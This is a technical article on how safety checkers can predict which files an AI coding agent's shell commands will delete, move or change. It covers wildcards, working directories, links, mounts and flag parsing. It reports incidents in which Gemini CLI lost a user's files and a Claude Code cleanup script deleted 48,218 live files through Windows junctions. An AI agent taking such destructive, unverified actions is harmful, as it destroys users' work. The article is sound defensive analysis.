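An agent can preview which files `rm *.log` would delete by first running `printf '%s\0' *.log`. The shell expands `*.log` as it would for `rm`, and `printf` prints the names without changing any file. The `\0` puts a null byte after each name. A line break would be ambiguous because Unix file names can contain line breaks but never null bytes, as *Fixing Unix/Linux/POSIX Filenames* (Wheeler, 2009) points out. This method isn't safe if the argument also contains a command substitution, because the preview would run it.

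A checker that expands wildcards itself can easily get a different list of files from the shell's. In Python, the `fnmatch` module lets `*` match hidden files, but the `glob` module doesn't. If nothing matches, `glob` returns an empty list, whereas bash normally passes the pattern itself to the program.

### The right shell, directory and user

If a harness written in Python starts commands with `shell=True`, Python uses `/bin/sh`. On Ubuntu this is dash, a shell that supports fewer kinds of pattern than bash. Zsh supports more than bash. For example, `rm *(D)` includes hidden files in zsh but is a syntax error in bash.

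The working directory can change within a line. In `cd build && rm *`, the wildcard matches files in `build`, so the checker has to account for the `cd` before it looks for matches.

The user matters because the shell can only match names that it has permission to read. Under the rules in The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), a shell that may not read a directory carries on as if the directory contained no matches. Suppose that only the administrator can read `/var/private`, and Ana, an ordinary user, runs this command:

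```
sudo rm /var/private/*
```

If a user who can't read `/var/private` runs `sudo rm /var/private/*`, their own shell expands the wildcard before `sudo` starts `rm` as the administrator. The shell finds no matches, so `rm` looks for a file literally named `*` and reports an error. A checker running as the administrator would wrongly predict that the command deletes every non-hidden file in the directory. That prediction would be correct for `sudo sh -c 'rm /var/private/*'`, because a second shell, running as the administrator, expands the wildcard.

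### Hidden files

A file is hidden if its name begins with a dot. Suppose that the directory `/home/ana/work` contains five items:

```
-rf
.env
notes.txt
old/          (300 pictures)
report.txt
```

By default `*` skips hidden files, so `rm *` spares `.env`, a file in which programmers often keep passwords. Bash's settings can change this:

| Setting in bash | What `*` becomes |
|---|---|
| Default | `-rf`, `notes.txt`, `old`, `report.txt` |
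| `shopt -s dotglob` | All five names |
| `GLOBIGNORE='*.txt'` | `-rf`, `.env`, `old` |
| `GLOBIGNORE='-*:.:..'` | `.env`, `notes.txt`, `old`, `report.txt` |
| `set -f` | `*`, because the shell expands no wildcards |

The variable `GLOBIGNORE` lists names that wildcards should leave out. According to GNU's *Filename Expansion*, setting it to any non-empty value also turns on `dotglob`, so someone who uses it to protect text files also lets `*` match `.env`. In *Filenames and Pathnames in Shell*, Wheeler (2010) suggests the value in the fourth row as a safety net against names that begin with a hyphen, but that value has the same side effect. Adding the pattern `.*` to the value makes `*` skip hidden files again.

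Other settings affect which names match and in what order. With `nocaseglob`, `*.log` also matches `APP.LOG`. The recent `GLOBSORT` variable can sort matches by size or date instead of by name, which matters for `mv` because its last argument is the destination.

A checker can read these options from a running bash with `shopt`, and the variables with `echo`. Like variables, the options usually don't carry over if the harness starts a new shell for each command.

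### When `.*` includes the parent directory

Every directory has two special entries, `.` for itself and `..` for its parent. POSIX allows a shell to include them among the matches for `.*` or to ignore them. Bash included them until version 5.2 (2022), which added the `globskipdots` option to exclude them and turned it on by default.

In a Gentoo Linux bug report, the pattern `.?` in an empty directory became `..` in bash 5.1.16 but stayed `.?` in 5.2.15. Another user argued that bash should turn off `globskipdots`, the option that controls this, in its POSIX mode so that scripts behave the same in different shells. Bash's maintainer, Ramey (2022), replied in *globskipdots is not disabled by default In POSIX mode* that he would leave it as it was. Apple still ships bash 3.2 with its computers, so new machines can also have the old behaviour.

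`rm` refuses to delete `.` or `..`, but many other programs accept them. Suppose that Ana wants to make the hidden files in `/home/ana/work` private:

```
chmod -R go-rwx .*
```

This command removes other users' access to its targets and, because of `-R`, to everything inside them. In bash 5.2 the only target is `.env`, but in bash 5.1 the targets include `..`, which is `/home/ana`, so the command changes permissions throughout Ana's home directory.

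### Double asterisks and braces

In some shells `**` matches through any number of subdirectories. Bash does this only if the user has turned on `globstar`, and otherwise treats `**` like a single asterisk. With the option on, GNU's *The Shopt Builtin* explains, `**` matches all files and "zero or more directories and subdirectories". In a directory that contains `top.log`, `build/app.log` and `build/old/x.log`, the command `rm **/*.log` gives these results:

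| Shell | Files deleted |
|---|---|
| Bash, default | `build/app.log` |
| Bash with `globstar` | All three |
| Zsh, default | All three |

Brace lists look like wildcards, but bash expands them without checking which files exist. `rm report.{txt,pdf}` always gives `rm` the names `report.txt` and `report.pdf`. A checker should keep a name in its prediction even if the file is missing, because another program may create the file before `rm` starts.

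A word can combine braces with a wildcard. In bash, `{build,dist}/*.log` becomes two patterns, and one can match while the other doesn't.

### When nothing matches

By default, bash passes an unmatched pattern to the program unchanged. With `nullglob` it removes the pattern from the argument list. With `failglob` it prints an error and doesn't run the command, which is also the default in zsh.

For `rm *.tmp` the choice hardly matters, because there is nothing to delete in any case. It matters more for a program that has its own rules for patterns or for a missing argument. `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders, meaning those whose history Git doesn't record. Suppose that someone runs `git clean -fd *.tmp` in a directory with no `.tmp` files at its top level:

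| Shell | What Git receives after `-fd` | What Git deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Bash, default | `*.tmp` | Untracked `.tmp` files in subdirectories |
| Bash with `nullglob` | Nothing | All untracked files and folders, except those it has instructions to ignore |
| Bash with `failglob`, or zsh | Git doesn't start | Nothing |

In the first row, Git applies the pattern itself and includes subdirectories in its search. If the current directory had contained one matching file, `a.tmp`, the shell would have replaced the pattern with that name and Git would have deleted only that file. A command may therefore still have targets when a checker finds no matches in the current directory.

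Even `rm` can delete a file when its pattern matches nothing. Wheeler mentions a file named `[abc].pdf`. As a pattern, this name matches `a.pdf`, `b.pdf` and `c.pdf`, but not the file itself. If none of those three exists, the shell passes the pattern to `rm` unchanged, and `rm` deletes the file named `[abc].pdf`.

The default also causes trouble in loops. If there are no text files, `for file in ./*.txt` runs once with `file` set to the pattern itself. A request to the Austin Group, which maintains POSIX, gave this as a reason to add `nullglob` to the standard, but the 2024 edition still requires the shell to leave the pattern unchanged. Wheeler's portable solution is to test that each file exists before using it.

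### A flag that no one typed

Ana now runs `rm *` in her directory of five items. She expects `rm` to delete the files and to refuse to delete `old`, because she hasn't typed `-r`. But the shell puts the file name `-rf` into the argument list, and `rm` treats it as two flags:

| Command | What `rm` receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `rm *` | `-rf`, `notes.txt`, `old`, `report.txt` | Deletes both text files and `old`, with its 300 pictures |
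| `rm -- *` | `--`, `-rf`, `notes.txt`, `old`, `report.txt` | Deletes both text files and the file `-rf`, but not `old` |
| `rm ./*` | `./-rf`, `./notes.txt`, `./old`, `./report.txt` | Deletes both text files and the file `-rf`, but not `old` |

After `rm *`, the file `-rf` is still there, because `rm` never treated its name as a target.

According to *The Unix-Haters Handbook*, which Wheeler quotes, a file name such as `-rf` becomes a flag because a hyphen sorts before letters, so `*` puts the name first. The position matters for programs that follow The Open Group's *Utility Conventions* (2013), which recommend that all flags come before the operands. The version of `rm` on Macs stops looking for flags at the first operand, so a file named `#draft`, which sorts before `-rf`, would keep `rm *` from treating `-rf` as a flag. GNU's `rm` normally accepts flags anywhere in the list, so the order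 makes no difference on most Linux machines.

File names like this are uncommon, and POSIX advises against them for files that people want to move between systems. They usually come from typing mistakes, such as a stray hyphen before a new name. In 1991 Larry Wall, who created Perl, advised against creating a file called `-rf`.

Few people want a wildcard to supply a flag, so a checker can stop every command where a wildcard match begins with a hyphen, with few false positives likely. It must expand the wildcards itself or record where each argument came from, because a typed `-rf` and a matched one look the same in the final argument list.

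### `--` and `./*`

Of the two remedies in the table, `--` signals to the program that everything after it is an operand under the POSIX guidelines, even an argument that begins with a hyphen. `./` changes the names passed to the program so that none begins with a hyphen. A pattern such as `/srv/*` needs neither, because all its matches begin with `/srv/`.

Wheeler recommends `./*` and advises against relying on `--`. People forget to type `--`, he argues, since most commands appear to work without it. Some programs also don't support it:

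- `echo` prints `--` like any other text. Bash Hackers Wiki's *End of Options* lists it as an exception to the POSIX rule, along with `test`, which checks conditions such as whether a file exists.
- `eval`, which runs text as a shell command, may accept `--` but doesn't have to.
- `find` accepts `--`, but still treats a later argument that begins with a hyphen as a search condition.

`./*` works with all of these because it doesn't depend on the program. But people can forget to use it, and Wheeler concedes that decades of teaching the habit haven't had much success. Oils, a newer shell, has an option for this problem called `no_dash_glob`. A harness could also add `./` to the pattern automatically.

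A program can treat a filename as an option even when no shell is involved. Wheeler gives a short Python program that reads the names in a directory and passes them straight to `cat`. If one of the files is named `-n`, GNU `cat` numbers the lines of the others. A checker that looks only for wildcards in shell commands would miss this case.

### Files that appear after the check

The shell expands a wildcard when it runs the command, so the matching files may have changed since the checker listed them. Suppose one agent proposes `rm /tmp/build/*` and the checker finds three old files there. A second agent then saves `results.csv` in the same directory. When the command runs, the wildcard matches four files, and `rm` deletes the new results along with the rest.

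An automatic check may leave a gap of only a few milliseconds before the command runs, and a new file is unlikely to appear in that time if only one agent uses the directory. The gap matters more in shared directories such as `/tmp`, on network drives and in projects where several agents work in parallel. It also grows when the harness waits for a person's approval, and the list of files may be an hour old by the time the user approves it.

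Sometimes the command itself creates the files that the wildcard matches. In `make && rm *.o`, `make` may produce hundreds of `.o` files that don't exist at the time of the check. A harness can't resolve the wildcard until `make` has finished, so it would have to run the two parts separately and check the second just before it starts.

For a simple command, the harness can close part of the gap by running the resolved list instead of the pattern. If the checker found `app.log` and `test.log`, the harness runs this:

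```
rm ./app.log ./test.log
```

A log file created after the shell expands the wildcard isn't in the list passed to `rm`, so `rm` doesn't delete it. If one of the two listed files has disappeared before `rm` reaches it, the command reports an error and deletes the other.

The harness should start `rm` directly and pass these file names as separate arguments. If it inserted them into a new shell command instead, it would have to quote each name. A long command could also fail, because `bash -c` takes the whole command as a single argument, which Linux usually limits to 128 KB.

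Even after a wildcard is resolved to a list of names, a name can come to refer to a different file before the command runs. If another program replaces `app.log` with a new file of the same name, `rm` deletes the new one. The harness can reduce this risk by recording each file's identification number and modification time during the check and comparing them just before the command runs, although a file could still change between the comparison and the deletion. A larger risk remains with `rm -r`, which deletes whatever it finds in a listed directory, including files added after the check.

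### Three names, 50,000 files

The number of matches can be far lower than the number of files a command affects. Suppose that `rm -r *` matches three names in a web project: `README.md`, `src` and `node_modules`, the folder where JavaScript tools store downloaded code. To find out how much the command would delete, a checker has to count what lies beneath each match:

```
find ./node_modules -print0 | tr -cd '\0' | wc -c
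```

`find` lists the folder and everything in it, with a null byte after each name. `tr` removes everything except the null bytes, and `wc` counts them. The results might look like this:

| Match | Files and folders |
|---|---|
| `README.md` | 1 |
| `src` | 199 |
| `node_modules` | 49,800 |

The count correctly includes hidden files. The shell skips hidden names when it expands `*`, but `rm -r` deletes everything inside the folders it is given, so `rm -r *` leaves `.env` in the current directory but deletes `src/.env`. Neither `find` nor `rm -r` follows symbolic links inside a folder. The count can be too high if the user lacks permission to delete some of the files, and too low if the checker lacks permission to read some of the folders. Counting can take minutes on a slow network drive, so a checker may stop at a limit and report "more than 10,000".

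The file count is also a poor measure of the damage. A programmer can usually download `node_modules` again with one command, while `src` may contain a day's work that exists nowhere else. A checker that required approval only above 1,000 files would interrupt the harmless `rm -r node_modules` and allow `rm -r src`. The checker could make the difference easier to see by showing the user each match with its own count, and it could use Git to check whether `src` contains uncommitted changes.

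## Which directory will the command really reach?

A path that doesn't begin with a slash is a relative path. The shell looks it up from its working directory, the folder it is currently in. `rm -r build` deletes `/home/ana/project/build` if Ana runs it in `/home/ana/project`, and `/srv/build` if she runs it in `/srv`. A checker that has the wrong working directory gets every relative path wrong, including those with wildcards.

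### When `cd` fails

Ana's project folder, `/home/ana/project`, contains `src` and `notes.txt`. An agent wants to clear out another folder there, `build`, and sends this line:

```
cd build; rm -rf *
```

If `build` doesn't exist, `cd` prints an error and the shell stays where it was. A semicolon doesn't make the second command depend on the first, so `rm` runs anyway and deletes `src` and `notes.txt`. Joining the commands with `&&`, the shell's "and", prevents this, because the shell then runs `rm` only if `cd` succeeds:

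| Line | If `build` exists | If `build` is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `cd build; rm -rf *` | Clears `build` | Deletes `src` and `notes.txt` |
| `cd build && rm -rf *` | Clears `build` | Deletes nothing |
| `rm -rf build/*` | Clears `build` | Deletes nothing |

The third version is the easiest to check, since it never changes directory.

A reader comment under Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* gives a more destructive example. The script enters the root directory, runs `cd $targetdir`, and then runs `rm -rf *`. If the target directory doesn't exist, the deletion starts in the root directory. (The failed `cd` in Steam's script did its damage differently, by leaving a variable empty.)

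`&&` protects only the commands it joins to `cd`. In `cd build && make; rm -rf *`, the semicolon lets `rm` run even if `cd` fails. `&&` also doesn't help when `cd` succeeds but enters the wrong directory. If `OUT` is empty, `cd $OUT` becomes a plain `cd`, which succeeds and goes to the home directory, so `cd $OUT && rm -rf *` clears the home directory. The variable `CDPATH` can also send `cd` to the wrong place. It lists directories where `cd` looks for a folder, so with `CDPATH=/srv`, `cd build` enters `/srv/build` if that exists, even when the current directory has its own `build`. `cd ./build` ignores the list.

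### A new shell for every command

Each shell has its own working directory, and a `cd` in one shell doesn't affect any other. If a harness starts a new shell for each command, an agent might send `cd build` and then, in its next command, `rm -rf *` to empty that directory. The second shell starts in the harness's default directory, usually the top of the project, so the command deletes the project's files instead. Both commands succeed, so the agent sees no error.

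In a harness that keeps one shell open, an old `cd` still applies many commands later. The command `rm -rf ../cache` deletes `/home/ana/project/cache` when run from `/home/ana/project/build`, but `/home/ana/cache` when run from `/home/ana/project`. An agent that has lost track of an earlier `cd` can easily delete the wrong one.

Some designs mix the two, starting a new shell for each command but carrying over the last directory. The harness then needs a rule for which directory to use next when a command times out before it can read the command's final directory. In all three designs, the harness can avoid the confusion by showing the agent the working directory's full path with every result.

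### Two meanings of `..`

`..` means the parent directory, but a directory reached through a symbolic link has two possible parents. In Ana's project, `data` is a link to `/mnt/big/data`. After `cd data`, bash stores the route she took and reports her location as `/home/ana/project/data`, which is the logical path. The operating system uses the physical path, `/mnt/big/data`.

| Command after `cd data` | Where `..` leads |
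|---|---|
| `cd ..` | `/home/ana/project` |
| `cd -P ..` | `/mnt/big` |
| `ls ..` | `/mnt/big` |
| `rm -rf ../old` | `/mnt/big`, so `rm` deletes `/mnt/big/old` |

By default, `cd` resolves `..` using the logical path, but other programs pass `..` to the operating system, which starts from the physical directory. If `data` is a symbolic link, an agent working there could run `cd ..`, look through a folder named `old`, return to `data`, and then delete a different `old` with `rm -rf ../old`.

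A checker makes the same error if it simplifies paths as text. Python's `os.path.normpath` turns `data/../old` into `old`, which is wrong here. `os.path.realpath` follows the link first and gives `/mnt/big/old`.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 an agent apparently moved files into a directory that didn't exist. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, had asked it to rename the folder it was in and to move the existing files into `anuraag_xyz project`. Gemini tried to create that folder next to the current one, and then ran this command on his Windows computer:

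```
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop, and his files were missing from the old one. Gemini told him that its command to create the folder had "likely failed silently".

Gupta's explanation, quoted in a Hacker News thread copied by the site frontpage, is that `move` renames a file when its destination isn't an existing folder. Each file would then have taken the name `anuraag_xyz project` and overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. Gupta also wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had produced this analysis with AI help.

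The first part of the explanation is plausible. According to tldr's *move*, a community reference page, `move` renames a file when the target isn't an existing directory. The repeated overwriting is more doubtful. A Hacker News commenter objected that `move` stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" when given several files. Another pointed out that the last file should have survived under the new name but doesn't appear in Gupta's listing. A third claimed that `move` creates the missing folder, which contradicts the first. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script (a file of Windows commands).

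It is also unclear which shell ran the command. The AI Incident Database refers to a transcript of a PowerShell conversation, and in PowerShell `move` is an alias for `Move-Item`, which normally won't overwrite an existing file. But Gemini could have started the older Command Prompt from inside that session. Gupta's account therefore supports the claim that the agent relied on a folder it hadn't confirmed, but doesn't establish how the files disappeared.

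The same typed command would have been safer on Linux. GNU's *mv* requires the destination to be a directory when there is more than one source, and a commenter on Hacker News showed it stopping with an error when the directory was missing. The protection disappears if an agent moves the files one at a time:

```
for f in *; do mv "$f" ../new; done
```

If `../new` doesn't exist and all the files being moved are ordinary files, each one replaces the previous one, as Gupta described. Writing `mv -t ../new "$f"` makes `mv` treat `../new` as a directory and fail if it isn't one. A checker can also require the destination to be an existing directory whenever several files share it.

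### What programs do with a link

Whether a command changes a link or the directory behind it depends on the program and on where the link appears. The table gives the default behaviour of rsync, a copying program, and of the GNU versions of the other programs, for a link to a directory:

| Program | Link given as an operand | Link met on the way down | `link/*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r` | Deletes the link | Deletes the link | Deletes the linked directory's contents |
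| `chmod -R` (permissions) | Changes the linked directory and everything in it | Skips the link | Changes the contents |
| `chown -R` (ownership) | Changes the link's own owner | Changes the link's own owner | Changes the contents |
| `find` | Lists the link | Lists the link | Lists the contents |
| `cp -r` | Copies the link as a link | Copies the link as a link | Copies the contents |
| `rsync -r` | Skips the link | Skips the link | Copies the contents |

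The last column is the same for every program because the shell follows the link before the program starts. It expands `link/*` to names such as `link/a` and `link/b`, and the operating system goes through `link` to reach them. As usual, `*` leaves out hidden files at the top level.

`chmod` is the exception in the first column, and a wildcard can change which directories it affects. `chmod -R go-rwx .` skips links inside the current directory because it encounters them while recursing. `chmod -R go-rwx *` makes those links operands, so it changes the permissions of the directories they point to. In Ana's project, only the second command would reach `/mnt/big/data`.

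A trailing slash on a symlink can also change which directory a command reaches. `rm -r link` deletes only the link, but on Linux `rm -r link/` deletes everything in the linked directory and then fails to remove `link/`, with the message "Not a directory". An agent could take that message to mean that nothing was deleted. The slash also makes `chown -R`, `find`, `cp -r` and rsync follow the link. Agents often add a trailing slash to directory names, so a checker shouldn't strip it before looking up the path.

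Flags can change these defaults. `find -L` and `cp -rL` follow every link, and `rsync -a` copies links as links instead of skipping them. `rm` has no flag for following links. Some defaults differ in the Mac versions of these programs, so a checker has to identify which version will run.

When a program copies files, links at the destination matter more than links at the source, because copying changes files at the destination. If `latest.txt` is a link to `report-may.txt`, then `cp draft.txt latest.txt` overwrites `report-may.txt`, while `mv draft.txt latest.txt` replaces the link and leaves `report-may.txt` unchanged.

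### Mount points

A mount point is a directory where the operating system attaches another file system, such as an external disk or a network drive. `rm` doesn't follow links, but it enters a mount point as it would an ordinary directory and deletes the contents.

`rm --one-file-system` would have protected the external drive in the Steam accident, but it doesn't protect a disk that is itself an operand. If an external disk is mounted at `/media/backup`, the flag protects it from `rm -r /media` but not from `rm -r /media/*`, because the shell makes `/media/backup` an operand and `rm` starts from that disk. GNU's `--preserve-root=all` covers this case by rejecting any operand on a different file system from its parent directory. `find`, `cp` and rsync have their own flags for staying on one file system, but GNU's `chmod` and `chown` don't.

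Linux can also use a bind mount to make an ordinary directory available at a second location. If both locations are on the same file system, `--one-file-system` does not prevent `rm` from deleting the original files. Containers, which isolate a program from most of the machine, often use bind mounts to give an agent access to a project. `/work` inside such a container may be `/home/ana/project` on Ana's computer, so deleting files in either place deletes them in both.

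Mounts also affect moves. `mv` only renames a file if the source and destination are on the same file system. Otherwise, according to the GNU manual, it copies the data and then removes the original. If a command moves three directories this way and the second fails to copy, the first stays at the destination, so a failed command can leave a project split across two file systems.

### 55,550 files through Windows junctions

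A developer reported on Reddit that in September 2026 a cleanup script written by Claude Code deleted 48,218 files the developer wanted to keep. The post has since been deleted, and no one has independently confirmed the account. The news site Developpez.com reports the loss only as alleged in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*.

The developer had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, ten went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing, without touching the live files. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that the project's own script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another script to clear out the old mirror.

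The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that redirects to another folder, much like a symbolic link, and these led back to the live project. The script followed them:

| Files | Number |
|---|---|
| In the old mirror, which the script was supposed to delete | 7,332 |
| In the live project | 48,218 |
| Deleted in total | 55,550 |

The deletion took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second, which left the developer little chance to notice and stop it. It also destroyed most of the project's Git data. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that Git's index survived and listed 7,221 paths, but the index doesn't hold the files' contents. A second copy of the history on GitHub would have survived, but the developer said he hadn't been using GitHub properly.

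The script did try to avoid links. Centrum.cz explains that it was written in Python and was supposed not to follow symbolic links, but Windows treats a junction as a different kind of object. Python's usual test, `os.path.islink`, returns false for a junction. A short invented script has the same fault:

```
for folder, subfolders, files in os.walk("old_mirror"):
    for name in files:
        os.remove(os.path.join(folder, name))
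```

By default `os.walk` doesn't enter symbolic links to directories, so this code looks safe and works as intended on Linux. On Windows it enters junctions and deletes the files in the directories they point to. Python 3.12 added a test for junctions, `os.path.isjunction`. Since version 3.8, Python's standard function for deleting a folder, `shutil.rmtree`, has removed junctions without deleting the files they lead to, so a cleanup that used it would probably have left the live files intact.

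TechRadar gives a different explanation, that the script protected the junctions but not the folders below them. This could happen if the script first listed everything and then tested each path separately. The test would protect `old_mirror\data`, which is a junction, but not `old_mirror\data\2024`, which is an ordinary folder reached through it. None of the reports includes the script, so it isn't clear which explanation is right. In either case, the script could have excluded all 48,218 live files by comparing each file's real path with the mirror's, using `os.path.realpath`, which resolves junctions anywhere in a path.

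### A procedure for checking the location

A checker can combine these rules into four steps.

1. **Fix the working directory.** Read it from the shell that will run the command, then follow each `cd` in the line. If a destructive command comes after a `cd` that might fail and `&&` doesn't connect them, predict both outcomes.
2. **Resolve the real path.** Make each target absolute and follow its links, including any before a `..`. If the program acts on a link itself, as `rm` does, resolve everything except the last part of the path.
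3. **Compare it with the allowed area**, such as the project folder, after resolving that folder's path too. Compare whole directory names, because `/home/ana/project-old` begins with the text `/home/ana/project` but is a different folder.
4. **Look below each directory** if the command is recursive. Find the mount points, and any links or junctions that the program will follow.

Here are the results for Ana's project, where `data` is still a link to `/mnt/big/data` and the allowed area is `/home/ana/project`:

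| Command | Real target | In the allowed area? |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -r data` | The link `data` | Yes |
| `rm -r data/*` | The contents of `/mnt/big/data` | No |
| `rm -r data/../old` | `/mnt/big/old` | No |
| `rm -r ../project-old` | `/home/ana/project-old` | No |
| `cd build; rm -rf *`, with `build` missing | Everything visible in `/home/ana/project` | Yes |

Without the exception for links in step 2, the checker would resolve the whole path in the first row to `/mnt/big/data` and wrongly stop a command that deletes only a link.

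Step 3 fails to flag the command in the last row because the command destroys the project without affecting anything outside it. Step 1 catches it only if the checker also verifies that the agent meant to delete these files. Gupta's files were also inside the folder where Gemini was supposed to be working. A list of allowed places limits how far a mistake can spread, but one of those places may contain most of what the user cares about.

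Resolving a path also doesn't show whether the file has hard links, which are additional names for the same file. Neither name redirects to the other. Deleting one name leaves the file available under the other, but if a file inside the project also has a name outside it, changing its permissions with `chmod` or overwriting its contents with `cp` changes the file under both names. A checker can read how many names a file has, though finding the others may mean searching the whole disk. As with wildcards, another program can change a link or mount a disk between the check and the command.

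## How can a tool know which arguments are files and what each flag does?

A correct argument list still doesn't show what a command will change, even after a checker has resolved every path in it. Each program gives its arguments their meaning, and a position, a flag, a prefix or one slash can decide what it overwrites or deletes:

| Command | What it changes | What decides this |
|---|---|---|
| `cp a b` | Overwrites `b`, or writes `b/a` if `b` is a directory | Position, and what `b` is |
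| `mv a b` | The same, and `a` disappears | Position, and what `b` is |
| `tar -xf a` | Writes the files packed in the archive `a`, replacing any with the same names | The flag `-x` |
| `dd if=a of=b` | Overwrites `b` | The prefix `of=` |
| `rsync -a --delete a/ b/` | Copies the contents of `a` into `b` and deletes everything else in `b` | The flag `--delete` and the slash after `a` |

A checker has to look at the disk before it can identify the target of a `cp` command. The POSIX page *cp* describes several forms of the command, and `cp` chooses between them by testing whether an operand is an existing directory. GNU's page *cp* lists two additional flags that change how `cp` interprets its arguments. In `cp -t b a`, the directory `b` comes first and the source `a` comes last, while `-T` stops `cp` from putting the copy inside `b`.

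A `tar` command doesn't contain the names of any of its targets, because those are inside the archive. The target of a `dd` command is in its arguments, which can come in any order, so `dd of=b if=a` has the same effect as `dd if=a of=b`. According to *dd(1p)*, a plain `of=b` empties `b` before the copy begins, unless `conv=notrunc` is also given.

With the slash after `a`, rsync deletes everything in `b` if `a` is empty, which can happen when `a` is the mount point of a backup disk that isn't plugged in. Without the slash, rsync would create `b/a` and delete files only inside that folder.

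### Flags, their arguments and operands

The Open Group (2013) sets out fourteen guidelines for the arguments of POSIX programs. They cover flags, option-arguments (values that belong to a flag) and operands. In `sort -r -o out.txt names.txt`, `-r` is a flag, `out.txt` is the option-argument of `-o`, and `names.txt` is an operand. `sort` reads `names.txt` and overwrites `out.txt`. A checker that treated every argument without a hyphen as an input file would miss the overwrite.

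Flags can share one hyphen, so `tar -xf a` means `tar -x -f a`. Only the last flag in such a group can take a separate argument, which makes some typing mistakes destructive:

- `tar -cfv backup.tar src` creates an archive named `v`, because `-f` takes the rest of its group as the file name. `backup.tar` becomes one of the files to pack.
- `tar -cf *.txt`, in a directory with `notes.txt` and `report.txt`, overwrites `notes.txt` with an archive that contains `report.txt`. The user forgot to name the archive, so `-f` took the first match.

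The guidelines help a checker divide an argument list into flags, option-arguments and operands, but they don't specify what the program does with them. Guideline 12 leaves the meaning of operand order to each program. The guidelines are also voluntary. According to the Open Group's rationale, they repeatedly use "should", and some old programs couldn't change without breaking existing applications. `dd`, which has no flags, still uses its original syntax.

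### Where programs depart from the conventions

GNU programs normally accept flags after operands because GNU's C library reorders the arguments so that the flags appear to come first, as GNU's *Argument Syntax* explains. If the environment variable `POSIXLY_CORRECT` is set, most GNU programs stop looking for flags at the first operand. A few always stop there, including `env`, which runs the command given in its operands. In `env rm -r build`, `-r` is therefore a flag of `rm`, not `env`.

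GNU programs also accept abbreviated long flags. GNU's *Common options* gives `rmdir --i` as an example, short for `rmdir --ignore-fail-on-non-empty`. A checker that looks only for `--recursive` will therefore miss `rm --rec`, which means the same thing. To expand abbreviations, the checker needs the complete list of long flags for the installed version, since a new flag can make an old abbreviation ambiguous.

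The Mac's versions of these programs come from BSD, another branch of Unix, and the same text can give different results:

| Command | GNU version | Mac version |
|---|---|---|
| `rm build -r` | Deletes the directory `build` | Refuses to delete `build`, then looks for a file named `-r` |
| `cp -R src/ dst`, where `dst` exists | Creates `dst/src` | Copies the contents of `src` straight into `dst` |
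| `sed -i -e 's/a/b/' notes.txt` | Edits `notes.txt` | Edits `notes.txt` and saves the old version as `notes.txt-e` |

In the second row, the Mac version can overwrite files in `dst` that the GNU version would leave alone. The versions differ in the third row because BSD's `-i` requires an argument, the suffix for a backup copy, and takes `-e` as that suffix. Some flags exist in only one version. For example, the synopsis in FreeBSD's *cp* (2025) has no `-t`, so `cp -t b a` fails on FreeBSD.

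Even on one machine, a command name can have two implementations. *coreutils gotchas* shows that the `echo` built into the shell behaves differently from the separate `echo` program.

### What a specification contains

A command specification is a machine-readable statement of which arguments name files and what each flag does to them. SaSh, the script analyser, uses specifications with three parts: a condition that should hold before the command, the facts that hold after it succeeds, and the facts that hold after it fails. Lazarek and colleagues give the complete specification for `rm`, here in words:

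| Call | Before, for each path | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm`, alone or with `-f`, `-i` or `-v` | The path is a file that an earlier command has read | The path no longer exists | No change |
| `rm` with `-r`, `-R` or `-d` | The path is a directory, or a file that an earlier command has read | The path no longer exists | No change |

In slightly simplified notation, the second row for a path *p* is:

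```
p ↦ (dir ∨ file_r)  ↠  ⟨ p ↦ del , ⊤ ⟩
```

The arrow `↦` gives the state of a path, `∨` means "or", and `file_r` is a file that a command has read. The angle brackets hold the outcomes of success and failure, and `⊤` means no new facts. The condition about reading is a rough test for data loss, because deleting a file that no command has read may lose the only copy of a result. The specification for `cat`, which prints files, marks its operands as read.

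Suppose that Ana's project contains a directory named `build`, and that the checker has looked up its state:

| | `rm build` | `rm -r build` |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | `build` is a file that something has read | `build` is a directory, or a file that something has read |
| Does it hold? | No, because `build` is a directory | Yes |
| Prediction | The command fails and `build` remains | The command deletes `build` |

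A tool can also apply specifications to commands in sequence. After `rm a.txt` succeeds, `a.txt` no longer exists, so running `cat a.txt` next violates the condition that the file `cat` reads must exist. SaSh warns only when it can show that a condition can't hold, so it doesn't warn if it has no information about a file.

The specification for `mv` catches the kind of data loss that Gupta described with Gemini CLI by requiring that, if the destination is a file, some command has already read it. Lazarek and colleagues tested a computing cluster script that used `mv` to move a list of files, one at a time, to the same destination. SaSh simulated three of these moves. From the second move on, the destination was a file that no command had read, so SaSh reported that the script loses data unless the destination is an existing directory.

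SaSh's specification for `rm` simplifies the program's behavior. `-d` deletes only empty directories, but the specification puts it in the same row as `-r`. `-f` makes `rm` succeed when a file is missing, but it is in the same row as plain `rm`, so a harmless second `rm -f a.txt` would violate the condition that the file exists. The rule that a failed call changes nothing is also wrong for some calls. If `b` is missing, `rm a b` deletes `a` and then reports failure. Lazarek and colleagues chose this all-or-nothing rule to limit the number of outcomes that SaSh has to track. A checker that decides whether a command may run should count every operand as a target, even if it predicts that the command will fail.

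SaSh also assumes that all the flags appear in the command's text and that every unknown argument is an operand. These assumptions let it choose the right row of the table, but they fail when a wildcard matches a file named `-rf`.

### Writing specifications by hand

Lazarek and colleagues wrote SaSh's small library themselves. Other research groups have done the same for their own tools. PaSh, which rewrites shell scripts so that parts of them run in parallel, comes with annotations that record a command's inputs and outputs and sort it into one of four classes:

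| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | Handles each line separately | `grep` in most uses |
| Parallelizable pure | Needs several lines, but a tool can combine partial results | `wc`, which counts lines and words |
| Non-parallelizable pure | Needs the whole input at once | `sha256sum`, which computes a checksum |
| Side-effectful | Changes files or depends on something outside its input | `rm` |

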